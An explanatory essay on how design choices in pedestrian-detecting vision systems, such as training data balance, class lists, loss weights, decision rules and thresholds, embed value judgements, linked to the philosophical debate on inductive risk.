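# Where value judgements enter computer vision: training data, loss weights and decision rules

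## How does a vision system decide that something is a person?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops software to identify what an image shows. A car can use this software to find the lane, traffic lights, other vehicles and people in its camera images, but all such software makes mistakes. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb from behind a parked van on a city street at dusk, and the coat appears in the camera image as a small grey patch against grey asphalt. The car may not brake if the software labels that patch as road, but software that labelled every grey patch as a person would make the car brake for shadows and manhole covers.

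Which of these mistakes happens more often depends partly on settings that engineers chose before the car reached the street. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) describes "gateways" through which ethical difficulties can enter a vision system. A gateway is a point in building the system where a technical choice determines which errors its makers tolerate. The paper gives three examples: how often each kind of object occurs in the training data, how much weight training puts on each kind of error, and the rule that turns the network's probabilities into a final answer. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also lists which categories the designers pick, how much data they collect, how much the network can learn and how powerful the hardware is.

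### Labelled images

A vision system learns from photographs in which people have labelled what is there. Each label is a class, or category, such as person, road or building. The designers choose the classes before anyone labels a picture, and the finished system can answer only with one of them.

Street scenes are commonly labelled in two ways, which lead to two different tasks. In semantic segmentation, every pixel gets a class, such as road or person. In object detection, the annotator draws a rectangle around each object, and the trained system outputs rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Segmentation gives the outline of things but cannot count them. The textbook chapter *Object Recognition* points out that two touching objects of the same class come out as a single region, so a couple walking arm in arm is one patch of "person". Detection can count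 the couple, but its boxes also include some of the street behind them.

Three public collections of labelled street scenes recur in research on these questions. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded the first, Cityscapes, in 50 cities, most of them German, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). It has 5,000 images with fine pixel labels and 20,000 with coarse ones. *CityPersons* (2017) later added pedestrian boxes to the 5,000, so the same images can now be used for both segmentation and pedestrian detection.

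*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is American and much larger. It contains 100,000 video clips of 40 seconds each from tens of thousands of drivers, with about as many clips from night as from day. Its labels support ten tasks, including detection, segmentation and tracking.

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of images focused on people, recorded while driving through 31 cities in 12 European countries in all four seasons. Annotators drew boxes around more than 238,200 pedestrians and riders in about 47,300 images, about 7,100 of which were taken at night.

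Researchers treat labels like these as the truth when they train and test a system, but people make them. Cordts and colleagues report that finely labelling one Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half, including quality control. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. The team defined 30 classes by weighing how often a thing occurs, how much it matters for the application and how laborious it is to label. They then dropped the rarest classes from the benchmark, which left 19.

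### Training

The system that learns from the labels is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes an image and outputs a probability for every class for each pixel (or each candidate box). In segmentation, the probabilities for one pixel add up to 1.

At first these probabilities are worthless. Training improves them using a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pixel is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the label is "person" and the network gave person a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.2 it is 1.61, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The training program adds up the losses, calculates which way to move each adjustable number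 to reduce the total, moves them all a little, and repeats this many times. *Object Recognition* explains that a count of wrong answers, though a more natural score, does not work for this purpose because it is not differentiable and so gives the program no direction in which to move the numbers.

For segmentation, the total loss covers every pixel of every training image, and each pixel counts the same. A street scene has many road pixels and few person pixels, so the network can lower its loss a good deal by getting road right while it is still poor at people. *Object Recognition* warns that the plain loss may favour large objects and neglect small ones, and recommends a weight for each class to compensate. Two of the three gateways belong to this stage: the share of road and person in the data, and the weight, if any, that the designers attach to each.

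### From probabilities to an answer

Suppose that in the street scene at dusk, the network gives the grey patch a 0.2 probability of being a person and a 0.8 probability of being road. The car needs a single class to act on, so a decision rule has to choose one. The usual rule, which papers call the MAP or Bayes rule, picks the class with the highest probability, so it labels the patch as road.

The usual rule, which picks the most probable label, makes the fewest errors possible if the network's probabilities match real frequencies, a property statisticians call calibration. Among 100 patches rated 80% road and 20% person, about 20 then show a person. Labelling every patch as road gives about 20 errors, all of them missed people, while labelling every patch as person gives about 80.

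Chan and colleagues give a closer case, with road at 51% and human at 49%, where the usual rule still reports road and the result could be fatal. In their earlier paper, they observe that when the network is very uncertain, the rule tends towards classes that were frequent in the training data, and that people and traffic signs are among the rarer ones. The rule looks neutral because it treats all mistakes alike. Other rules assign a weight, known as a confusion cost, to each kind of mistake, and can report a person at a probability well below one half.

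Training the system on more pictures of people at dusk might raise the pedestrian's score above 0.2, as might giving missed people a heavier weight during training. A different decision rule could report a person even if the score stayed at 0.2.

In object detection, the corresponding setting is a confidence threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. A less conspicuous setting, applied around the same point, limits how much boxes can overlap. Detectors tend to produce several overlapping boxes for one person, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it by more than the limit. In a group of people, this can delete a real person's box. Braun and colleagues found such cases among their detector's errors, with pedestrians who were mostly visible but stood too close to somebody else. A higher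 limit would have kept their boxes but let through more duplicates elsewhere.

The next step depends on the car's design. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic design, dominant for more than two decades, in which separate modules work one after another. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their speed by tracking them between video frames. Prediction forecasts where they will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), the modules often pass on only a few descriptors of each object, such as position, velocity and distance, and nobody has yet shown a practical way to stop errors from accumulating along the chain. In this kind of design, the 0.2 is not passed on after the decision rule, so the planner receives data showing nobody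 on that stretch of road.

Many newer systems use one network trained for the whole task, from camera to steering, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a perception component that still outputs objects for the later steps. Waymo's cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so these sensors may still detect a pedestrian whom the camera software misses.

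### Counting misses and false alarms

To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on labelled images that it has not seen in training and compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes. The two never match exactly, so researchers need a standard for "close enough". They use intersection over union, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. Suppose an annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives 0.6. The usual minimum is 0.5, so this counts as a correct detection. If the box were 20 pixels off, the figure would drop to 0.33, and the result would count as two errors, a missed person and a false detection.

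Segmentation uses the same measure on pixels. If a person covers 1,000 pixels, and the network labels 900 pixels as person and is right about 800 of them, the intersection is 800 and the union is 1,100, for a score of 0.73. Cordts and colleagues point out that somebody close to the camera covers so many pixels that people further away hardly affect the result, so they added a second version of the score that corrects for size.

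Once the boxes have been matched to pedestrians, the detector can be scored by counting its hits and errors. Suppose the test images contain ten pedestrians, and the detector reports twelve boxes, eight of which match a pedestrian. The two unmatched pedestrians are misses, or false negatives, and the four unmatched boxes are false alarms, or false positives. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector found, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, here 8 out of 12, or about 67%.

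These figures belong to one setting of the confidence threshold. For the same imaginary detector at three settings they might look like this:

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 90% | 10% | 45% |

In any real detector, some people, typically those who appear small, dark or half hidden in the image, score lower than some lamp posts, so no threshold can separate the two groups without error. Lowering the threshold can let in more of both, so it never increases misses or reduces false alarms, while raising it never reduces misses or increases false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a detector that pulls the two groups of scores further apart. Some misses can't be fixed by any threshold, because the detector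 never proposed a box for that person.

Chan and colleagues measured the same trade-off in a trained segmentation network by changing only its decision rule. In the part of the Cityscapes images where road is the most common class, the usual rule gave a recall of 95.0% and a precision of 89.9% for people. A rule that prioritised people on the street raised recall to 99.8%, but precision fell to 41.1%. A rule that prioritised the car's passengers gave the highest precision, 93.9%, but recall fell to 70.1%.

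The right balance between missed people and false alarms depends on how the system is used. Braun and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a detection rate of about 90% was acceptable in driver assistance as long as there were practically no false alarms. That makes sense with an attentive driver, who will notice most of the people the software misses and will soon switch off a system that brakes for no reason. This reasoning doesn't hold without a driver, and Braun and colleagues say that performance then has to be much higher.

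Researchers who compare pedestrian detectors usually avoid choosing a single threshold. They use the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images up to one per image. *SecMLOps* (2026) explains that this measure is popular in driving research because a car needs an upper limit on false alarms per image. So even this measure includes a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable.

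The miss rate also depends heavily on which pedestrians are in the test. One of the detectors that Braun and colleagues trained had a log-average miss rate of 8.1% for pedestrians of reasonable size and visibility, and 33.9% for those with 40% to 80% of the body hidden. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) reports a plain miss rate of 87.3% on frames selected to expose failures. A miss rate quoted without its test set is therefore close to meaningless.

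Most published comparisons use the easier, "reasonable" group. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, object that this group is defined by height in pixels and by visibility, and that missing a pedestrian in a distant crowd matters less than missing one right in front of the car. They calculated that an automated car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop, and that a pedestrian at that distance is roughly 190 pixels tall in a Cityscapes image. They proposed a separate score for clearly visible people of at least that height. When they checked the images, they also found that the usual test left out some pedestrians standing directly in front of the vehicle.

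## Why call a technical setting a value judgement?

Feifel and colleagues wanted a separate score for people close to the car because missing them does more harm. Since the 1940s, some philosophers of science have argued that such judgements are part of the technical work, not moral opinions added from outside, because anyone who draws a conclusion from uncertain evidence has to decide how much evidence is enough.

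### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known version of the argument is Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner starts from the premises that scientists accept or reject hypotheses and that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore have decided that the evidence is strong enough. For Rudner, how strong it must be depends on how morally bad a mistake would be.

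Rudner points out that we would demand much more certainty before concluding from a sample that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient than before concluding that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone there had put the question that way.

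Rudner thought earlier arguments for values in science were too weak. They relied on the fact that scientists have personal biases and choose their topics partly for moral reasons. A defender of neutral science can reply that the choice of topic comes before the research and that bias is a failure to do the research properly. Accepting a hypothesis is harder to dismiss this way because it is part of the research.

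The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, as Douglas (2000) recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Douglas argues that values bear on how much evidence to require, given the consequences of a mistake, but are not evidence themselves. A researcher who wants a chemical to be harmless, for example, has no more reason to believe that it is.

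The argument also applies to vision systems. "This grey patch is road" is a hypothesis, and a system that labels the patch as road has accepted it. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, offers a modern counterpart to the drug and the buckles in software that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. We would tolerate lower accuracy if the software switched on an office light than if it kept a car from hitting people.

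### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

Rudner's argument depends on the premise that scientists accept hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956) rejected this premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. In his view, scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on that probability.

Jeffrey first shows that a person can act sensibly without accepting any hypothesis. Suppose a skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, trying the ice has an expected value of 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3 on Jeffrey's scale, against 0 for staying on the shore, so the skater should try it. If a soaking were ten times as bad, the expected value would be 4 − 10 = −6, and the skater should stay on the shore, even with the same opinion of the ice.

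Jeffrey then considers a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give a certain probability that the whole batch is free of active virus. Jeffrey argues that whether this probability is high enough to accept the hypothesis depends on what the vaccine is for, which the hypothesis does not specify. The probability might be high enough for inoculating a pet monkey but too low for inoculating a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore give either the vet or the physician the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to everyone does not help, since it would be wrong for the monkey. The problem is worse for a law of nature, which people use for so many purposes that there is no single measure of the harm from accepting it wrongly. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should give the vet and the physician the same probability and let each decide,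 or else make a separate decision for each use.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the scientist still makes a value judgement, only one step earlier. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This answer is rather weak, because a scientist who writes down 0.9 instead of 0.8 has committed to something, and other people will act on it. Jeffrey counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and that it would be hard to put into practice even with one. Nor did it match real science, he conceded, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws with no probability attached. He wrote that these difficulties might be fatal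 to his own account but could not save Rudner's.

Later philosophers have tried to defend Rudner's conclusion without relying on his exact premises. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that his argument is flawed. But she argues that scientists who advise policy makers must still make value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

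### A network that does report probabilities

A segmentation network comes closer to Jeffrey's ideal than most scientists do. For the grey patch at dusk, it outputs probabilities of 0.2 for person and 0.8 for road but does not select an action. The odds of road are four to one, the same as for the skater's ice, and whether the car should treat the patch as road likewise depends on what happens if that is wrong.

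Jeffrey's reply therefore moves the value judgement to the decision rule, where somebody still has to make it. He never denied that decisions involve values. But his reply assumes that the decision-maker receives the probability, as the physician in his example does. The planning software in a classic modular car does not receive it.

The argument from the child and the monkey is also weaker when the designers know what their system is for. A company that trains a network for its own driverless cars knows that a miss can kill someone. A supplier that sells one detector for lorries, parking cameras and automatic shop doors is like Jeffrey's scientist, and would do better to deliver scores and let each buyer choose a threshold.

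Jeffrey's account also explains how a rule can reasonably report a person at a probability of 0.2, even though the report looks false because the patch is probably road. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a decision is a choice of action rather than the acceptance of a hypothesis. On this reading, the label "person" is an instruction to treat the patch as a person, which can be sensible even if the patch turns out to be asphalt.

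It is harder to settle whether the 0.2 itself is free of value judgements. Douglas argues that researchers take inductive risks when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, long before anyone accepts a theory. People who later use the results cannot weigh those risks because they never hear about them.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, published by Dow Chemical toxicologists in 1978. They fed rats the chemical for two years, then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts from the same slides. The seven pathologists also disagreed among themselves, so they voted and counted agreement among four of them as a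 consensus.

Someone who classes every doubtful slide as harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, which may lead to weak regulation and harm public health. Classing them all as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry may pay for unnecessary controls. Douglas considers whether it would help to hide each rat's dose from the pathologists. If the doubtful slides were spread evenly across the dose groups, a habit of calling them one way or the other would largely cancel out. In this study, however, most of them came from rats on the higher doses, which the pathologists could recognise anyway from other liver damage.

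People who label street scenes face similar cases. An annotator who sees a dark smudge beside a parked van has to choose a label, and the network will learn from it. A rule such as "if in doubt, label it as a person" would change how the network learns to classify such smudges. Here too, the doubtful cases are unevenly spread, and they are mostly people who are far away, badly lit or half hidden.

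Value judgements can also enter through the training loss. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, examines binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as patients with and without cancer. Their designers can assign a penalty to each kind of error, and training then minimises the total penalty. The data alone do not determine the model, because different design choices can produce models that fit the same data but disagree about new cases. Karaca concludes that value judgements enter both when designers build the model and when somebody decides whether to use it. These may be different people with different values. The argument is strongest where designers do set such penalties. Someone who trains with the plain cross-entropy loss has not set any explicitly, although that loss also determines how much each pixel counts.

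A defender of Jeffrey has a good answer to some of this. Suppose that a heavier weight on people raised the grey patch's score from 0.2 to 0.4, while only one in five such patches showed a person. The new score would be wrong, and anyone with enough labelled images could discover this by counting. The designers could then correct the probabilities to match the real frequencies, and use their views about how bad each error is only in the decision rule.

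But the counting has to be done on a particular set of images. Suppose the network rates 100 patches at 0.2 and 20 of them show a person, so it seems well calibrated. If 50 of the patches come from lit streets and contain 5 people, and the other 50 come from unlit streets and contain 15, the true share is 10% in the light and 30% in the dark. A rating of 0.2 is therefore too low on unlit streets, where people are hardest to see, and nobody will notice unless someone decides to check those streets separately.

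Calibration does not make a network informative, either. If a network gave every patch the same probability of showing a person, equal to the share of patches in the data that do, it would be perfectly calibrated on that data and useless in a car. How well a network tells a dark coat from asphalt depends partly on which pictures somebody thought worth paying for. Jeffrey's reply is therefore only partly successful. With some effort, designers can keep their weighing of misses against false alarms out of the probabilities, but they still have to choose the streets and the people for which the probabilities will be good.

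We can use the argument from inductive risk to identify where values can affect a number, but we have to measure how much they change it. In a similar debate about climate models, as Karaca notes, the philosopher Wendy Parker objected that a colleague had exaggerated the influence of social values on estimates of uncertainty.

### From science to machine learning

Much of the philosophical work on values in machine learning concerns its use in courts rather than in cars. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, examines software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, including its use in sentencing in the Wisconsin case State v. Loomis. He argues that such systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because designing them requires trade-offs.

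In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson (2024) criticises the common practice of admitting that values affect the training data and the use of the results while treating everything in between, including the design choices inside the algorithm, as neutral. She reads the long dispute about fairness in recidivism software as a continuation of the older argument about inductive risk. She also argues that nobody can draw a firm line between scientific virtues, such as simplicity, and social values. One of her examples is a sleeping drug whose trials kept the science simpler by treating the male body as the standard case. The trials took no account of metabolic differences between men and women, so women took doses that were too high.

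By 2023 the conclusion had appeared in a machine learning textbook, which Sterkenburg quotes as stating that inductive inference makes models "deeply value-laden". Sterkenburg thinks some of the arguments for this are too quick. The fact that data never settle a conclusion does not show that social values do, because designers also have reasons that concern only whether an algorithm will learn well. He still agrees that judgements involving other values are unavoidable once people put those reasons into practice. This more limited position suits computer vision. An engineer may prefer one network design for the technical reason that it handles small objects better, even though the decision to care about small objects may have been a moral one.

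Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method or general rule can resolve all the trade-offs in an inquiry, and that it is better to make the choices openly. A formula for the best threshold, for instance, needs a number for how bad it is to miss a person, and engineers have to choose that number because the formula cannot supply it.

### Is accuracy neutral?

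A developer might object that there is nothing to choose, because the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, whoever is affected. On this view, favouring some people over others would introduce values.

Somebody has to decide how to count mistakes. The simplest way counts a missed pedestrian and a falsely detected one as one mistake each. This expresses the view that the two are equally bad, which few people would hold if asked. The highest-probability rule also treats all mistakes equally. Chan and colleagues call this attitude "robotistic" and observe that it conflicts with common moral intuition.

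The unit of counting also matters. Counting pixels gives more weight to large and nearby things, while counting objects gives a child the same weight as a litter bin, if litter bins are among the classes. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) make a broader point about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Somebody has to decide which tasks matter enough to include, and they argue that a value-neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable.

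Accuracy also competes with other qualities a developer could pursue. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, became dominant partly because researchers came to judge models by their accuracy when data and computing power are plentiful. Judging them by robustness or ease of interpretation would have favoured other methods. In their view, the emphasis on accuracy helps to concentrate power in organisations with large resources, and harms privacy and the environment. These concerns are remote from the task of detecting a pedestrian at dusk, and a car maker could share them and still want the most accurate network available.

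The objection is partly right. People who disagree about whether misses or false alarms are worse can all welcome a network that makes fewer of both. Counting both kinds of error equally may also be a reasonable stopgap when nobody knows what a system will be used for. But neither defence applies when a developer has a finished network, knows its use, and picks the setting with the fewest total errors. The total doesn't show how many misses the developer has accepted to avoid false alarms.

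### Consequences, values and responsibility

People who call a technical setting a value judgement may mean that it has ethical consequences, that it expresses somebody's values, or that somebody is responsible for it. One of these can be true of a setting without the others being true.

It is easiest to show that a setting has consequences. The decision rules that Chan and colleagues compared found very different shares of the people in the same images, which could matter to those people whatever the engineers intended. The philosopher Zina Ward, whose classification of how values relate to choices Sterkenburg adopts, regards this kind of claim as close to a tautology. If errors have practical effects outside science, the choices behind them affect things that people care about.

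The claim that a setting expresses a value is a claim about reasons, and Ward distinguishes two kinds. A politician who owns a nursing home company votes for better healthcare for the elderly because it will make him money, but defends the vote by pointing to inequalities in care. The money is his motivating reason. The inequality is a justifying reason, meaning that it would support the vote whether or not it motivated him.

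Suppose an engineer uses the highest-probability rule because it is the software's default. Chan and colleagues write that people often do not recognise such choices as choices. This engineer has no view about how bad misses are relative to false alarms, so the rule affects pedestrians without expressing the engineer's values. But to justify the rule for a driverless car, the engineer would have to appeal to values to explain why missing a person should count no more than stopping needlessly.

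Not everyone accepts that motives matter here. Sterkenburg mentions that the philosopher Eric Winsberg rejects psychological accounts like Ward's in favour of a "logicist" one. On such an account, a rule that makes sense only if all errors are equally bad could imply that value judgement even if nobody ever made it. Rudner seems closer to this view. He said he was analysing what it means to accept a hypothesis, and left it to sociologists and psychologists to discover what working scientists think about.

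Responsibility does not depend on how that dispute is settled. A landlord who never thinks about the gas boiler has expressed no opinion about the tenants' lives, but is still answerable if it poisons them, because landlords ought to think about boilers. Douglas argues similarly that excusing scientists from considering the predictable consequences of their errors treats them as not morally responsible for what they do as scientists. She notes that researchers usually take their level of statistical significance, which sets how readily a study reports an effect, from the tradition of their field or from a software package. Inheriting a default this way explains why researchers did not think about it, but does not show that they had no duty to.

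The word "predictable" matters because an engineer who could not have known what a setting would do differs from one who never asked. It may also be unfair to blame the engineer alone. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that programmers may be unaware of what their settings imply, and suggest that addressing this problem is partly the organisation's task. The organisation already has procedures for designing safe products, and could teach its developers to look for ethical problems in the same way.

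## How does the make-up of the training data affect who is detected?

Developers looking for ethical problems in a vision system have to start with its training data, because every later setting works on what the network learned from that data. The first thing they choose is the list of classes.

### The list of classes

The simplest list of classes has only one for people. A detector that uses it labels a child chasing a ball, a road worker and someone in a wheelchair all as "person", which is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting them. A careful driver makes finer distinctions, because children may run into the road without looking, a worker may have to stay in the lane, and a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Planning software that receives only the label "person" has little basis for treating these people differently.

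Some datasets label different groups of people separately. *ROADWork* (2024), a collection of images from road works in American cities, has separate classes for workers and police officers. *nuScenes* (2019) describes a large set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore with 23 labelled categories, including several types of pedestrian. But as Ma, Peri and colleagues point out in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023), the standard nuScenes benchmark merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class and ignores pushchairs. Most of these pedestrians are adults, so a detector can score well on the class while detecting children poorly.

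An earlier paper from the same project, *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), retrained existing detectors with the classes kept separate. Average precision, which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds, was 0.1 out of 100 for children. The score also counts a child labelled as an adult as an error, so it does not mean that the detector overlooked nearly every child. Ma and colleagues found that their detectors most often confused rare classes with the most common class in the same family, which for people is adult, and a car would probably brake for a person with either label.

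It is worse for a person to have no label at all. In object detection, everything outside the annotators' boxes counts as background. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) gives the example of an unlabelled person standing in traffic. Training on such an image teaches the network that this shape is not a person, and if the image is used for testing, a correct detection counts as a false alarm. The same survey notes that benchmarks define pedestrians differently, since some include riders and people standing still. Even a written definition can be ambiguous. In *InfraParis* (2023), a person may be sitting on a chair, while a rider is anyone using a device to travel, so a wheelchair user seems to fit both classes.

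Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, propose deriving the list of classes from what the car has to do and what happens if it fails. They went through the German road traffic regulations and noted the car's duties towards each kind of object. Two kinds share a legal class only if the duties are identical. They then split classes where collisions differ in likelihood or severity, for instance because a pedestrian has no crush zone. Finally, they added classes that people can tell apart by sight, such as trees and walls. They arrived at 49 legal and safety categories, compared with 23 in nuScenes.

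Mori and colleagues wanted a list of classes that reflects how bad each confusion is. Mistaking a tree for a pole may not matter at all, whereas mistaking a person for a pole can be critical. Mistaking a child for a dog may also be worse than mistaking a dog for a child. They arranged their classes in a hierarchy, but the distance between two classes in it is the same in both directions, and they concede that it captures severity only in part. They also used only one country's law and have not yet tested whether a car drives better with their classes.

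Longer lists also leave fewer pictures for each class. Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by training with three labels for every object, so that a child counts as a child, a pedestrian and an object. The network can then use the far more numerous examples of adults to learn features that children share with them. The benefit was small, with one detector's average precision on the rarest classes rising from 3.5 to 4.3.

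### Few people, and few children among them

Some classes have far more examples than others. In *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) counted the pixels in 20,000 Volkswagen images that included motorways and country roads. About 13 million pixels showed people and 1.5 billion showed drivable surface, a ratio of about 1 to 115.

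The degree of imbalance depends on whether pixels or objects are counted. *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020) reports that the classes in Cityscapes are severely imbalanced by pixel count. But *Semantic Information for Object Detection* (2023) counted objects in part of the same dataset and found that 33.1% of those in the training images were people on foot and 2.9% were riders. City streets have many people, but each covers few pixels. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish class imbalance, where some classes appear more often, from size imbalance, where some objects cover more pixels.

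A dataset that shows many people may still show few of a particular kind. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled the apparent age and means of transport of more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets. Three of these have already been described. The others were KITTI, an older German set; Tsinghua-Daimler, which mostly shows cyclists in Beijing; and nuImages, a companion to nuScenes.

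| Dataset | Children | Age unclear | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.71% | 4.13% | 0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 0.32% | 1.40% | 0% |
| CityPersons | 2.34% | 5.85% | 0.05% |
| EuroCity Persons | 1.32% | 3.20% | 0.09% |
| BDD100K | 0.94% | 3.64% | 0.08% |
| nuImages | 0.95% | 2.72% | 0.04% |

The figures for children are probably too low. Annotators were told to choose "kid" only for someone clearly recognisable as one, up to about 12 years old, and in every dataset they marked more people as "unknown" than as children. When five annotators labelled the same people, their agreement on age, corrected for chance, was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also left out everyone whose box covered less than 6,000 pixels, and a child must be closer to the camera than an adult to fill a box that size. Even if the true share were several times higher,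 children would still be a small minority.

Roughly 60 of the 90,000 people are wheelchair users, about three of them in CityPersons. That is too few to train or test a detector on. A detector that misses half of all wheelchair users would still find all three about one time in eight, and its developers might conclude that it had no problem detecting them.

### What a shortage does to the probabilities

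Scarcity lowers the class prior, which is how often a class occurs in the training data. It also gives the network fewer examples to learn from. These two effects need different remedies.

The prior matters most when the image itself is unclear. Suppose x stands for the appearance of the grey patch at dusk. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that it shows a person rather than road:

p(person | x) / p(road | x) = [p(person) / p(road)] × [p(x | person) / p(x | road)]

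The ratio p(person) / p(road) compares the two priors. The ratio p(x | person) / p(x | road) compares how often people and road look like this patch. If they look like it equally often, the odds equal the ratio of the priors, which strongly favours road because it is so common.

Priors can also vary across the image. In the Volkswagen data, people never appeared in the upper part of the picture. Chan and colleagues warn that a network trained on this data will tend not to predict people there, which might be wrong where the street goes uphill.

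Suppose the designers sample person patches r times as often during training. This multiplies the ratio of the priors by r. People and road look the same as before, so the other ratio doesn't change, and the odds are also multiplied by r. For the grey patch, the odds of a person were 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If r = 5, they become 1.25, a probability of 1.25 / 2.25, or about 0.56, so the highest-probability rule then reports a person.

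But the street has not changed, so the new probability is far too high. Anyone who knows r can correct it by dividing the odds by 5. The correction matters more as r grows. Making person pixels as common as drivable ones in the Volkswagen data would take an r of about 115, which would raise the grey patch's probability of being a person to about 0.97.

Developers often repeat whole images rather than patches, which also repeats the road in those images. Suppose 10 of 100 images contain people, and all 100 contain the same amount of road. Showing those 10 images five times as often gives 140 images, 50 of them with people. Person pixels increase fivefold and road pixels by 40%, so the odds of a pixel showing a person rather than road grow by a factor of about 3.6 instead of 5. If every image contained people in the same proportion, repeating them all would not change the odds.

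The same calculation applies to groups within a class. If designers sample children five times as often but still label them "person", the odds of "person" rise about fivefold for patches that look like a child and hardly change for patches that look like an adult.

Multiplying the odds after training can't make up for a lack of examples. With only three wheelchair users in the data, the network can't learn to separate what wheelchair users have in common from what those three happened to be wearing. If the finished network gives a wheelchair user and a bicycle rack the same score, multiplying the odds raises both equally. The developers need training pictures from which the network can learn how the two differ.

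### Leaving a group out on purpose

Researchers can test the effect of missing examples by removing a group from the training data and seeing who is detected less often. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) did this in *WIDER-FAIR* for face detection, which finds faces without identifying anyone. One annotator labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 images from an existing collection. About 71% of the dataset was labelled White, and the rest was labelled Asian, Black or Indian.

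The researchers trained a common detector, YOLOv5, on the full range of faces, then trained it again with one ethnic group left out each time. They used the same number of training images for every version and tested every version on the same images, which were about equally difficult for each group. They repeated each training run three times and averaged the results. The table gives recall for three of the four groups, and disparity, measured as the standard deviation of recall across all four.

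| Left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.025 |
| Black faces | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.033 |
| Indian faces | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.021 |

Leaving Black faces out of the training data lowered recall on those faces by two to three percentage points compared with leaving out another group. It also raised the disparity above the 0.024 measured with all groups included. Asian and Indian faces did no worse when they were left out, presumably because the network could learn what it needed from the other groups' faces.

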